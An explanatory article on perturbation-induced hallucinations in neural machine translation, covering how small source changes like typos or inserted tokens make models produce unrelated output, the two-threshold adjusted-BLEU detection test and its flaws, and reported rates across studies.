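# Perturbation-induced hallucinations in machine translation models

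## What is a perturbation-induced hallucination in machine translation?

A perturbation-induced hallucination is a failure of neural machine translation, which uses neural networks to translate text between languages. It occurs when a model translates a sentence adequately, but a small change to the sentence, such as a misspelling or an extra word at the front, causes the model to produce a translation that has little or nothing to do with the sentence. The new translation is often fluent, so a reader who does not know the source language has no sign that it is wrong.

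Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) give an English-to-Chinese example in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*. Their model translated well a text that begins "Republicans Abroad are not running a similar election" and goes on to discuss delegates, a convention and the value of each vote. Random deletion then removed five letters, so that the text began "Repulicans Abroad ar not runing a simila election" and, near the end, "of" became "o". An English speaker can still understand the text, but the model produced a Chinese sentence saying roughly that administrators may keep or delete anything in the comments under their control. This output mentions neither Republicans nor an election, and it resembles the notice that a website prints under its comment section. The error occurred even though the model was trained on 18 million sentence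 pairs and scored within about a point of the most comparable published system on a standard news test.

The perturbation is the change to the source sentence, and it can be even smaller. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) added "or", one of the most common words in English, to the start of a sentence about the everyday use of Italian and the religious use of Latin, and left the rest unchanged. The March 2023 version of ChatGPT returned a Croatian sentence that means "They are mysterious figures who hide behind the Spartacist Alliance."

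### How a neural model translates

Most translation models handle one sentence at a time. They learn from a large collection of source sentences paired with their translations. Training adjusts the model until it gives high probability to those translations.

The model processes text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, a piece of a word or a single character. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give 8,000 to 32,000 word pieces as a common vocabulary size. One way to build such a vocabulary is byte pair encoding, a compression technique that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted to splitting words. The procedure starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighboring symbols that occurs most often in a body of text, merges the pair into a new symbol, and repeats this thousands of times. Frequent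 words end up as one token, and rarer words stay in pieces. A Google system that used a related method, for example, split "feud" into "fe" and "ud". "Republicans" is common enough in news text that it may well be a single token, but "Repulicans" almost certainly is not, so a missing letter can replace one familiar token with several that have rarely appeared together.

The model itself has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the source tokens x₁, …, xₙ and computes for each of them a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. It can draw on the whole sentence for every vector, so a change to one token can alter the vectors of all the others. The decoder then writes the translation token by token. In slightly simplified form:

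h = encoder(x₁, …, xₙ)

yₜ₊₁ = decoder(h, y₁, …, yₜ)

Here h stands for the encoder's vectors and y₁, …, yₜ for the tokens the decoder has already produced. Each new token therefore depends on both the source sentence and the translation so far. The translation so far strongly guides the choice of the next token. After "administrators have the right to", for example, a decoder could continue plausibly without using the source. A bad start also tends to persist, because every token the decoder produces becomes input for the next one. During training, the decoder always continues from the correct translation, so it is not trained to recover from its own mistakes.

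Cross-attention is the link between the decoder and the source. At each step the decoder forms a query vector from its current state. The mechanism compares this query with a key vector for every source token and converts the results into positive weights that add up to 1. The decoder then receives a weighted average of the source tokens' value vectors. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and with d as the length of a key vector, the operation is

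CrossAttention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. Since the weights must add up to 1, they have to fall somewhere, even at a step where no source token is of any use.

At each step, the decoder assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and a search procedure chooses among them. Greedy search always takes the most probable token, which can produce a less probable sequence overall. In a toy example from Jurafsky and Martin, "yes" has probability 0.5 as the first word and "ok" has 0.4, but the best continuation of "yes" has probability 0.4 and the best continuation of "ok" has 0.7. Greedy search chooses "yes" and ends with a sequence of probability 0.20, although the one that starts with "ok" has 0.28. Beam search keeps several partial translations, drops the least probable at each step, and chooses one at the end. Xu and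 colleagues used beam search with four candidates, so the notice about comments was not the result of a greedy choice of first token.

Researchers need an automatic score to compare translations in bulk, and in this literature they usually use BLEU or a variant of it. BLEU measures how many of the word sequences in one text, normally one to four words long, also occur in another, and it penalizes outputs that are too short. Scores run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. The comparison text is normally a human translation, but in work on perturbations it is often the model's own earlier output. A score near zero then means that two translations by the same model share almost no wording. Because BLEU does not measure meaning, two good translations that use different words can also score low against each other.

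### Hallucination under perturbation and natural hallucination

A machine translation model produces a *hallucination under perturbation* when its translations of a sentence and of a perturbed version of that sentence differ drastically. It produces a *natural hallucination* when its translation of an unaltered sentence is severely inadequate. Researchers at first used the word "hallucination" loosely. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) drew this distinction in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, and most later work follows it.

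These definitions call for different comparisons. To recognize a natural hallucination, someone has to compare the output with the meaning of the source, or at least with a human translation. A program can in principle detect hallucinations under perturbation in thousands of sentences by comparing two outputs of the same model for each one. This comparison is informative only if the first translation was good, because if the model already failed on the clean sentence, we couldn't attribute a second failure to the perturbation. The usual detection procedures therefore require a minimum quality of the first translation before they look at the second. Under this condition, a hallucination under perturbation occurs when a model translates the original sentence adequately but produces a drastically different translation after a small change to the source.

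A translation can change drastically after a perturbation without losing all connection with the source. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues collected cases by comparing translations before and after a perturbation, then checked how many a separate detector for natural hallucinations would also flag. It flagged more than 85 percent. The rest usually contained critical mistranslations, and some were in the wrong language or copied the source. The label "perturbation-induced hallucination" therefore covers some outputs that few people would call hallucinations if they saw them on their own.

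Raunak and colleagues also sorted natural hallucinations into detached and oscillatory ones. A *detached* hallucination is fluent but unrelated to the source. For example, a German sentence in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) invites guests to go up to their rooms, open the windows and enjoy the view, but the model translated it as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." An *oscillatory* hallucination is an inadequate translation that repeats words or phrases. The same model translated a sentence explaining the term "aporia" as "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." Of 208 fluent hallucinations, the paper's annotators found that 118 had no relation to the source and 90 kept some trace of it, like the output that turned a complaint about ticket prices in Stockholm into a description of a hotel in the center of Stockholm. Detachment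 is therefore better described as "little or no relation to the source" than as "no relation".

Raunak and colleagues applied the two labels only to natural hallucinations, but the same patterns also occur after perturbations. Xu and colleagues divided their induced cases similarly, into outputs that get stuck repeating and outputs that are relatively fluent. The comment notice is one of the fluent ones.

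### How it differs from an ordinary error

Most damage from a typo is local. If a model mistranslated "runing" in the sentence about Republicans, or left it in English, the rest of the translation would still be about an election, delegates and a convention. This is ordinary degradation, which can include serious mistakes. Guerreiro and colleagues (2022) do not count a mistranslated name or date as a hallucination, however harmful, because the output is visibly an attempt to translate that part of the source. In a hallucination, the translation also fails for parts of the sentence that were not altered. The clause about delegates at the convention contained no typo, but none of its content appeared in the translation.

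The two kinds of damage are hard to tell apart in aggregate scores. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) describes a test on 200 sentences that a Romanian–English model translated well. The experimenters inserted a symbol that stands for any out-of-vocabulary word at different positions and measured the BLEU overlap with the model's original output. The score dropped most when the symbol came early in the sentence and less as it moved toward the end. At worst it fell to about 30 out of 100, while an Estonian–English model stayed above 50 in the same test. A score of 30 still means a good deal of shared wording. If that score is for the whole set, as seems likely, it could come from 200 translations that each lost something or from a smaller number that collapsed while the others hardly changed. Only the collapsed translations would be hallucinations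 under perturbation.

In the same experiment, "e", a frequent Romanian word, was less harmful in the same positions, and the paper concludes that the model lacks robustness to rare words. The conclusion may be right for that model, but it does not apply to hallucinations under perturbation in general, since "or" was enough to cause one in the ChatGPT example, and Raunak and colleagues deliberately drew their inserted tokens from the hundred most common in the training data.

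### Where the term comes from, and why the effect interests researchers

The term comes from *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), by Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, which later papers cite as Lee et al. (2018). The paper applied it to translations "completely untethered from the source material". *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) confirms that this first use concerned perturbed inputs, and traces the word to its present, much wider use for false statements by language models.

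Perturbations are useful to researchers partly because natural hallucinations are rare. In their 2022 study, Guerreiro and colleagues cite earlier estimates of 0.2 to 2 percent of translations for text of the kind a model was built for, and they expected their own, cleaner data to lie near the bottom of that range. Finding a few natural hallucinations therefore means searching through a great many good translations. With perturbations, researchers can produce hallucinations on demand and use as a control the good translation that the same model gave for nearly the same sentence. Xu and colleagues collected 2,200 such pairs and used them to compare the model's inner workings when it translated well and when it hallucinated.

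The other reason is that a correct first translation largely rules out the explanation that the model never learned what it needed, whether because the vocabulary was missing, the subject was unfamiliar, or there was too little training data for the language. The model translated the sentence about Republicans correctly before five letters were removed, so its later failure can't be due simply to a lack of knowledge. Something about how the model uses what it has learned must be fragile.

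Xu and colleagues perturbed sentences from the model's own training data. The model may have memorized the translation of such a sentence, in which case a correct translation before the perturbation shows only that it can translate that exact string of tokens, not that it can translate similar sentences. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues chose test sentences to avoid overlap with the training data of the M2M models, the dedicated translation models in their study. These models still hallucinated on some sentences after a perturbation, though rarely, so memorization of the exact sentence is unlikely to explain every good translation before a perturbation.

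## How do researchers decide that a changed translation counts as a hallucination?

Someone who reads Chinese can easily see that a sentence about Republicans has been mistranslated as a notice about website comments, but counting such cases across thousands of sentences requires a fixed rule. Definitions of hallucination in machine translation tend to be qualitative and subjective, according to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), so researchers often identify cases by hand. For hallucinations under perturbation, they mostly use variants of an automatic test that Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2018. The test uses two thresholds to check that the original translation was good enough and that the translation of the perturbed sentence has almost nothing in common with it.

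### The two-threshold test

In its usual form the test has five steps:

1. Translate the original source sentence with the model.
2. Compare this translation with a human one, and keep the sentence only if the score is above the first threshold.
3. Make a small change to the source sentence.
4. Translate the changed sentence with the same model.
5. Compare the new translation with the model's first translation, and count a hallucination if the score is below the second threshold.

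After step 2, researchers use the model's own first translation to represent the meaning of the source and no longer use the human translation.

Raunak and colleagues wrote the procedure as an algorithm that takes a model, a set of source sentences with human translations, and a list of tokens. The program translates each sentence and continues with that sentence only if the result scores above 0.09 against the human translation. It then puts the first token on the list at the front of the source sentence and translates again. If the new translation scores below 0.01 against the earlier one, the program adds the sentence to its collection of hallucinated samples. It repeats this with every token on the list, always starting from the unaltered sentence, so one sentence can enter the collection many times. In their experiments, the list held 30 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most common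 in the training data.

The 2018 version tested more tokens and positions. The online tutorial *Hallucination* describes four groups of tokens: the 100 most common, the 100 least common, 100 drawn at random from the rest, and punctuation marks. The experimenters inserted them at the beginning, at the end, just before the last token, or somewhere in the middle. Raunak and colleagues used only common tokens, to keep the perturbations plausible, and inserted them only at the beginning, which they considered the most reliable trigger. They also inserted whole words before the program split the text into pieces. The earlier procedure worked on text that was already split, so it could insert a word fragment that nobody would type on its own.

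### Adjusted BLEU

Both thresholds apply to a modified form of BLEU. Ordinary BLEU combines four precisions, p₁ to p₄. The precision pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the new text that also occur in the comparison text, where a repeated sequence counts at most as often as it occurs there. The score is

BLEU = BP × p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × p₃^w₃ × p₄^w₄

with each weight w normally set to 1/4. BP is the brevity penalty. It equals 1 if the new text is at least as long as the comparison text, and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where c is the length of the new text and r the length of the comparison text.

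Because the formula multiplies the precisions, two sentences that share no sequence of four words score 0, even if they share many single words. That makes ordinary BLEU a poor instrument for separating a very different translation from a merely reworded one. Adjusted BLEU drops the longer sequences, as *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* (2022) explains, and looks only at single words and word pairs:

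adjusted BLEU = BP × p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂

Later accounts differ on the two BLEU weights. *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation* (Sánchez-Cartagena, Esplà-Gomis and colleagues, 2021) gives 0.8 for single words and 0.2 for word pairs, while the tutorial gives 1.0 and 0.8. The first version is more plausible because BLEU weights normally add up to 1. The adjustment was also meant to reward any words in common, which weights of 1.0 and 0.8 hardly do, since they treat pairs as almost equally important. The calculations below therefore use 0.8 and 0.2, with the other weights noted where they would change the result.

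### A worked example

Suppose that a German–English model receives "Die Katze schläft auf dem alten Sofa". The human translation is "the cat is sleeping on the old sofa", and the model produces "the cat is asleep on the old couch". Six of the model's eight words also occur in the human translation, as do four of its seven word pairs. The lengths are equal, so the brevity penalty is 1 and the score is

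(6/8)^0.8 × (4/7)^0.2 ≈ 0.71

This is far above 0.09, so the sentence stays in the test. The experimenter then adds "und" ("and") to the start of the German sentence. The table shows four translations the model might produce, each scored against "the cat is asleep on the old couch".

| New translation | Shared words | Shared pairs | Adjusted BLEU | Hallucination according to the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
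| and the cat is asleep on the old couch | 8 of 9 | 7 of 8 | 0.89 | No |
| members of parliament voted against the new budget | 1 of 8 | 0 of 7 | 0 | Yes |
| members of parliament voted on the new budget | 2 of 8 | 1 of 7 | 0.22 | No |
| a cat naps on an old sofa | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 | Yes |

The first two results are right. The sentence about voting against the budget shares only "the" with the first translation. That one word would score (1/8)^0.8, or about 0.19, if only single words counted, which is well above the threshold of 0.01. The score is 0 only because the two sentences have no word pair in common.

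The other two results are wrong. Replacing "against" with "on" leaves the sentence about parliament just as unrelated to cats, but it adds the word pair "on the", which raises the score to more than twenty times the threshold. The last translation is adequate, but the test counts it as a hallucination because it shares no word pairs with the first one.

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a single shared pair of consecutive words keeps the score above 0.01 until the output is about 175 words long, unless the brevity penalty is severe. For sentences of normal length, the test therefore effectively checks whether the two translations share any such pair. The weights of 1.0 and 0.8 would make it stricter, because an output of 20 words or more would count as a hallucination if the translations had only one pair in common. The sentence about voting on the budget would score 0.05, so it would still not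 count as one.

Longer sentences make false alarms less likely but missed hallucinations more likely. Two adequate translations of a long sentence will nearly always share a word pair, so false alarms like the napping cat should be uncommon outside very short sentences. But two unrelated English sentences of 30 words can easily share "of the" or "in the", and then the test misses a real hallucination.

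Many programs smooth a precision of zero, which means that they replace it with a small positive number. One common method adds 1 to both the number of matches and the number of pairs. In the sentence about voting against the budget, p₂ then becomes 1/8 instead of 0, and the score rises from 0 to about 0.13, so the test would no longer count the output as a hallucination. Two programs that both compute "adjusted BLEU with a threshold of 0.01" can therefore give different results for even the plainest case in the table.

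The first threshold is also easy to pass when sentences are short. If the model had translated the original German sentence, which is about a cat, as "members of parliament voted on the new budget", the translation would have scored 0.22 against the human translation as well and passed as good. With weights of 1.0 and 0.8, it would have failed. A threshold of 0.09 removes many very poor translations but doesn't guarantee that the rest are adequate.

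### How the thresholds differ between studies

Later studies kept the two-threshold test but changed the score, the cutoffs and sometimes what they perturbed. In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) left the source sentence unchanged and inserted the symbol for an unknown word into the beginning of the translation, which the decoder then had to continue. This tests how the decoder reacts to a damaged partial translation, so their cases are not hallucinations under perturbation in the sense used here. Xu, Guerreiro and their respective colleagues perturbed the source with misspellings, changed capitalization and inserted tokens.

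| Study | Score | First translation must score | New translation must score | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues; Raunak and colleagues | Adjusted BLEU (0 to 1) | above 0.09 | below 0.01 | None |
| Ferrando and colleagues | BLEU (0 to 100) | at least 20 | at most 3 | None |
| Xu and colleagues | BLEU (0 to 1) | above 0.3 | below 0.03 | BLEU between the output and the perturbed source below 0.5, to remove copies |
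| Guerreiro and colleagues | spBLEU (0 to 100) | above 9 for every model | below 3 | Only the best 20 percent of the remaining sentences, by average score across models |

The numbers in different rows are not directly comparable. A limit of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 looks the same as a limit of 3 on a scale from 0 to 100, but the first applies to adjusted BLEU, which counts sequences of up to two words, and the second to ordinary BLEU, which counts sequences of up to four. Without smoothing, ordinary BLEU is 0 for any two translations that share no four-word sequence, so a reworded translation is more likely to fall below the second limit. spBLEU is ordinary BLEU computed on word pieces from one tokenizer for all languages, which makes it fairer to languages with little training data.

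Guerreiro and colleagues computed spBLEU with smoothing. In the standard implementation, an unrelated 8-token output that shares exactly one token with a comparison text of the same length scores about 5.5. Such an output scores below their limit of 3 only if it has at least 14 tokens. The effect on their counts is probably small, because their sentences came from Wikipedia, where most are longer than that. But on the cat sentence, their limit would not have counted the output about voting against the budget as a hallucination.

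Researchers also differ in which text they compare the new translation with. Raunak and colleagues, like Xu and colleagues, compare it with the model's first translation. Guerreiro and colleagues describe both of their thresholds as quality scores, which implies that they compare both translations with the human one. The choice matters when the first translation is poor but passes the first threshold. If the perturbation happens to improve the translation, a test that compares the two outputs would count the improvement as a hallucination, while a test that compares each output with the human translation would not.

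Researchers chose all of these limits on practical grounds rather than deriving them from a theory of what a hallucination is. Xu and colleagues chose theirs by looking at translations. Guerreiro and colleagues took theirs from earlier papers, and *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* keeps 0.01 because it worked well in preliminary experiments.

The first threshold also determines which sentences a study tests. A limit of 0.3 restricts the test to sentences that the model translates quite closely to the human version. Guerreiro and colleagues were more selective, requiring every model to pass and keeping only the top fifth of sentences. This gave them the same sentences for every model and the same sample size for every language, but left out most of the harder material. They found only a very weak correlation between the quality of the original translation and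 hallucination after a perturbation, so choosing sentences that all models translate well may lower the hallucination count less than one might expect.

### What the test gets wrong

The test's main weakness is that it does not use the source sentence. It measures only how much the translation changed, so readers must infer that the new output is detached from the source. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their detection does not explicitly target detachment. The inference is usually sound, since their separate detector for natural hallucinations agreed in most cases. In the other cases, several things besides detachment can produce a very low score.

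A translation can score 0 because it is in the wrong language. If the model translated the German sentence as "le chat dort sur le vieux canapé", the French would be correct but would share no words with the English translation. An output that repeats the German would score 0 too. The filter used by Xu and colleagues removes such copies, but it would not catch the French sentence. This problem occurs in practice with language models. Most of the cases that Guerreiro and colleagues found with ChatGPT were translations into the wrong language, outputs that ran on with extra text, or failed attempts to translate.

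The test can also count a truncated translation as a hallucination. If the model begins correctly and then stops, every word and word pair in its output matches the first translation, so both precisions are 1 and the score equals the brevity penalty. This penalty falls below 0.01 when the output is less than about 18 percent as long as the first translation. If the first translation had 30 words, the test would count a correct five-word opening as a hallucination, but not a six-word one.

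Whether the copy and the five-word opening are errors of the test depends on the definition of hallucination. Agarwal and colleagues counted four kinds of output as hallucinations: fluent text unrelated to the source, ungrammatical text that repeats itself, text that stays largely in the source language, and text that jumps to the end of the sentence. Under that definition, both are correct detections. Raunak and colleagues left copies and shortened outputs out of their categories of natural hallucination, but their algorithm for perturbed sentences has no step that removes them. They therefore use a broader definition of hallucination for perturbed sentences than for unperturbed ones.

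Flagging a free paraphrase as a hallucination is a false alarm under any definition. These false alarms are most likely when the target language allows many word orders or the sentence is short. They are also more likely when the system samples its output randomly, as ChatGPT did in the study by Guerreiro and colleagues, because two runs on the same sentence can then differ even without a perturbation.

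The test can miss hallucinations that keep some trace of the source. If the model translated the perturbed cat sentence as "the cat is the cat is the cat is", four of the nine words and two of the eight pairs would still count as matches. The score would be about 0.40, far above the second threshold, even though the output is a clear case of oscillation. The test could also miss an output like the one that turned a complaint about ticket prices in Stockholm into a description of a Stockholm hotel, if it kept a phrase such as "in Stockholm" from the correct translation. Because the test can miss these partial failures but count a correct translation in the wrong language as a hallucination, its total could be higher or lower than the actual number of detached translations.

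Some researchers have applied the second half of the test to ordinary text. *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* compares each translation of an unaltered sentence with the human translation, and counts a natural hallucination if adjusted BLEU is below 0.01. This avoids slow manual checking, but it lacks the original test's control, an earlier good translation showing that the model could handle the sentence. Also, if the human translation in the data belongs to a different sentence, the method counts the mismatch as the model's error.

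### Rates per sentence and per trial

Even with a perfect test for hallucinations, there are two ways to measure how often a model hallucinates. The rate per trial is the share of all perturbed sentences that lead to a hallucination. The rate per sentence is the share of original sentences for which at least one perturbation leads to a hallucination, so it rises with the number of perturbations researchers try.

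Suppose that each insertion has a 1 percent chance of causing a hallucination, independently of the others, and that the experimenter tries 30 tokens on each sentence. The probability that none of them causes one is 0.99^30, or about 0.74, so the test will flag about 26 percent of the sentences. For the same model, the share would be about 10 percent with 10 tokens and about 63 percent with 100.

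The wide search of 2018 would magnify this effect. Three groups of 100 tokens and four positions allow 1,200 insertions per sentence, not counting punctuation. If an experimenter tried them all, and each had an independent 0.1 percent chance of being flagged, the test would flag about 70 percent of sentences.

False alarms add up in the same way. If the test wrongly flags one harmless translation in a thousand, 30 trials per sentence will add about 3 percent of sentences to the collection by mistake. That error is negligible if the true rate is 50 percent, but if the true rate is 1 percent, most of the flagged sentences would be mistakes.

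Results from Raunak and colleagues show that real trials are not independent. In one set of 100 training sentences, chosen because the model appeared to have memorized them, 51 sentences produced at least one hallucination, and there were 431 hallucinations in total. If all 100 sentences passed the first threshold, the program ran 3,000 trials, so about 14 percent of trials produced a hallucination, compared with 51 percent of sentences.

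If those 431 hallucinations had been spread over the trials at random, about 99 of the 100 sentences would have had at least one. In fact, 49 had none, and the other 51 had hallucinations with an average of more than eight of the 30 tokens. Because some sentences were much more vulnerable than others, the calculation that assumes independent chances shows how far the per-trial and per-sentence rates can differ, but it can't convert one into the other.

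The rate per trial is closer to what a user would want to know, which is how likely one stray word is to ruin a translation. The rate per sentence is the share of sentences with a weak point that a search of a given size can find. Either rate is hard to interpret unless the study also states how many perturbations it tried on each sentence and how many sentences passed the first threshold. For example, Xu and colleagues collected 2,200 pairs from 50,000 original sentences, but dividing 2,200 by 50,000 does not give a hallucination rate, because they selected only samples with a source length of 30 for their analysis.

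## Which changes to the source sentence cause hallucinations, and how often?

Researchers have caused hallucinations by inserting a token, dropping letters, capitalizing words or deleting words. The rates range from about 1 in 17,500 altered sentences to 73 percent of the sentences tested. Much of this spread comes from how many changes the researchers tried on each sentence and which outputs they counted. All of the models are old and small by current standards, and each translates in one direction between two languages. Raunak and colleagues, for instance, used models with 42 million parameters, while later multilingual translation models have as many as 12 billion.

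### One inserted token

The 73 percent figure comes from 2018 experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, who wrote that hallucinations "are easy to find with a simple search". They worked mainly with recurrent German–English models. A recurrent network reads a sentence one token at a time and carries a summary, called its state, from each token to the next. Their basic model had a one-layer encoder that read the source in both directions, a two-layer decoder, and attention between them. According to the tutorial *Hallucination*, their search produced a hallucination for 73 percent of the sentences in a 2016 test set when the model used greedy search.

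This is a rate per sentence, and the search allowed more than 1,200 insertions for each one, so even a very small chance of hallucination per insertion would produce it. The figure also includes translations that stayed largely in German or jumped to the end of the sentence, so the share of sentences with a fluent, unrelated translation was probably lower.

Raunak and colleagues found far fewer vulnerable sentences among those not selected for memorization. For each of three measures of memorization, they compared the 100 most memorized training sentences with 100 random others, adding the same kind of common tokens to the start of each sentence. In the three random sets, 1, 2 and 4 sentences produced at least one hallucination. Together they produced 8 hallucinations, or about 0.09 percent of 9,000 trials if every sentence passed the first threshold.

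The hallucination rates per trial may be close in the two studies, even though the shares of sentences affected, 1 to 4 percent and 73 percent, are far apart. If the study with the lower figure had tried 1,200 insertions on each sentence instead of 30, a 0.09 percent chance per trial would have produced a hallucination for about 66 percent of sentences. This calculation assumes independent trials, but a sentence that is vulnerable to one token is often vulnerable to many, which would lower the 66 percent. Eight cases are also too few for a reliable estimate. Still, the number of insertions tried per sentence could explain much of the gap, even though one study used recurrent models on test sentences and the other used newer models on training sentences.

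### Decoding, vocabulary and architecture

According to *Hallucination*, using beam search instead of greedy search in the 2018 experiments reduced the share of vulnerable sentences from 73 to 48 percent, so the share that withstood every insertion rose from 27 to 52 percent. If the insertions acted independently, it would have taken about twice as many to make 73 percent of sentences vulnerable under beam search, because 0.52 × 0.52 is about 0.27. Each insertion was therefore about half as likely to cause a hallucination under beam search as under greedy search.

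The improvement plausibly comes from beam search's ability to recover from a wrong first token. If an inserted word makes a wrong first token slightly more probable than the right one, greedy search has to keep the wrong token, while beam search can still choose a translation that starts with the right one.

On unaltered text, however, a wide beam can make hallucinations more common. *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) reports a test on sentences from subject areas outside the training data. People checked 200 translations from each system at a beam size of 1 (greedy search) and another 200 at a beam size of 50. With the wide beam, the proportion of hallucinations was, in relative terms, 44 percent higher for a model with standard training and 33 percent higher for a model trained with minimum risk training, which scores whole translations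 instead of one token at a time.

According to *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, a wide beam lets unlikely openings survive the first few steps. In an invented example, a hallucination begins with a token of probability 0.02, and the next ten tokens have a probability of 0.9 each because the decoder has started on a stock phrase that is easy to continue. Its total probability is 0.02 × 0.9^10, or about 0.0070. An adequate translation of the same length, with a probability of 0.6 at every step, has a total probability of 0.6^11, or about 0.0036. A narrow beam would probably drop the hallucination at the first step, but a beam of 50 might keep it, and it would then score higher than the adequate translation.

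The two findings are compatible. A beam of moderate size may protect a model from a bad first token, while a very wide one can lead it to choose a translation with an improbable opening. The manual checks compared only sizes 1 and 50, so they don't show what happens at the moderate sizes that translation systems normally use. They also covered natural hallucinations on unfamiliar text, where the adequate translation may already have a low probability.

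Agarwal and colleagues also tried the recurrent model with wider layers, of 512 or 1,024 units, and with vocabularies of 16,000 or 32,000 byte pair encoding codes. Apart from beam search, *Hallucination* marks only one of these changes as a significant improvement, the vocabulary of 32,000 codes. A larger vocabulary leaves more words whole, which may help the model process the source correctly after an insertion. But it also changes the test, because the 100 least common tokens in a larger vocabulary are different and usually rarer.

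The same researchers also tested a tiny Transformer, with two layers of 128 units. Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks in machine translation. They have no running state, and instead use attention at each layer to let every token's vector draw directly on the vectors of all the other tokens. This one hallucinated on average 15 percent of the time. If that is again a share of sentences, the chance per insertion was about one-eighth of the recurrent model's, because 0.85 to the eighth power is about 0.27, the share of sentences for which the recurrent model did not hallucinate.

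Transformers may be much safer, but one tiny model is weak evidence for that. Its BLEU score was 17.5 out of 100, slightly below that of the recurrent models, so better translation can't explain its greater robustness. However, a weaker model may have fewer translations that pass the first threshold, and those that pass may belong to easier sentences. Raunak and colleagues used larger, six-layer Transformers, and half of the most memorized sentences were still vulnerable to at least one of 30 common tokens.

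### Where the extra token goes

Accounts of the 2018 results disagree about how the position of an added token affects hallucinations. *Hallucination* first states that a token at the beginning of the source produces the fewest hallucinations, but later states that a common token at the beginning is the most reliable way to produce one. Raunak and colleagues read the 2018 experiments in the second way, so they chose the first position. Xu and colleagues also put their tokens at the front and cited both earlier papers in support.

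The second reading is more likely to be right. Two research groups relied on it when they designed their experiments, and both obtained hundreds of hallucinations from insertions at the front. But neither group compared the front with other positions, so their results show that inserting there works well, but not whether it works best. The tutorial's first statement is probably a misreading of a graph, though the two statements could also describe different models, since the second comes from a passage about models trained on perturbed sentences.

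*Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* reports a separate Romanian–English experiment in which the symbol for an unknown word did the most damage when it came early in the sentence. This agrees with the second reading, but it could also happen if the symbol were equally likely to disrupt the translation at any position. Suppose that, wherever it appears, the symbol ruins a third of the translations from that point onward and leaves the others intact. The affected translations lose everything if the symbol comes at the start, but only their last quarter if it comes three-quarters of the way through, so the average score is higher when the symbol comes later.

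The two-threshold test similarly favors tokens inserted at the front. It does not count a translation that goes wrong halfway, because the first half still matches the earlier translation. A token near the end therefore counts as a cause of hallucination only if it disturbs the output from the first few words, which it can do because the encoder lets a late token influence the vectors of earlier ones. Inserting a token at the front probably does cause the most hallucinations as researchers count them, but it is unknown how much of that advantage would remain if the measure also counted translations that go wrong halfway.

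### Common, rare and unknown tokens

The experiments do not settle whether rare tokens cause more hallucinations than common ones, although many descriptions of the effect blame rare tokens. *Hallucination* reports that common tokens at the start of the sentence were the most reliable trigger in the 2018 results. Raunak and colleagues used only common tokens, so they could show that these can cause hallucinations, but not that they cause more than rare ones. Xu and colleagues inserted common, mid-frequency and rare tokens as well as punctuation marks, but report one total for all their insertion cases.

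The main evidence on the other side comes from *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution*, where the symbol for an unknown word harmed translations more than the frequent Romanian word "e" ("is") did. The researchers had reason to suspect this symbol because, among 10,000 Romanian sentences whose English translations people had rated from 0 to 100, those containing an out-of-vocabulary token had the lowest ratings.

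A model that splits words into pieces can represent almost any word, so out-of-vocabulary tokens often come from unusual characters. One source sentence reports that the journalist Ludmila Gorbul founded a periodical called "Cugetul". The model translated it as a sentence about a subparagraph of a European directive, and the paper identifies the opening quotation mark as an out-of-vocabulary token. In the raw ratings, though, an unknown character could be a sign of other difficulties, since sentences with unusual punctuation may also contain more names and foreign words. The insertion experiment removes this problem because the researchers added the symbol only to sentences that the model had translated well (rated 85 or higher).

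But the insertion experiment compared only one symbol with one word, and they differ in more than frequency. "E" has a meaning and a place in Romanian grammar, while the unknown symbol can stand for anything. Rare tokens also differ from unknown ones, because even the 100 least common tokens in a vocabulary occur in the training data. The model has had some chance to learn how to translate them, whereas the unknown symbol may carry hardly any information about its translation. Unknown symbols could be more harmful than common words, and common words more harmful than rare ones.

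The effect also depends on the model. The Romanian–English model had noisier training data than the others in its collection and was known to hallucinate often on ordinary text. The unknown symbol affected the Estonian–English model much less, and that model rarely hallucinated without it. The experiment does not separate the effect of the training data from that of the language.

A fair comparison would insert several tokens from each class into the same sentences at the same position and count hallucinations instead of measuring the average drop in score. The 2018 experiments came closest to this design, using 100 tokens in each of three frequency classes.

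### Misspellings and capital letters

Xu and colleagues compared three perturbations in one English–Chinese model, a Transformer of the standard "base" size. Starting from 50,000 sentence pairs in the training data, they deleted characters at random, capitalized the first letters of random words, or put one random token at the front. They collected these numbers of hallucinations, each paired with the good translation of the original sentence:

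| Perturbation | Pairs collected | Share of the 2,200 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One token inserted at the front | 1,307 | 59% |
| Misspellings | 623 | 28% |
| Capitalized first letters | 270 | 12% |

Dividing these numbers by 50,000 probably underestimates the true rates, because the restriction to sentences of 30 tokens and the first quality threshold reduced the number of sentences that could contribute a pair.

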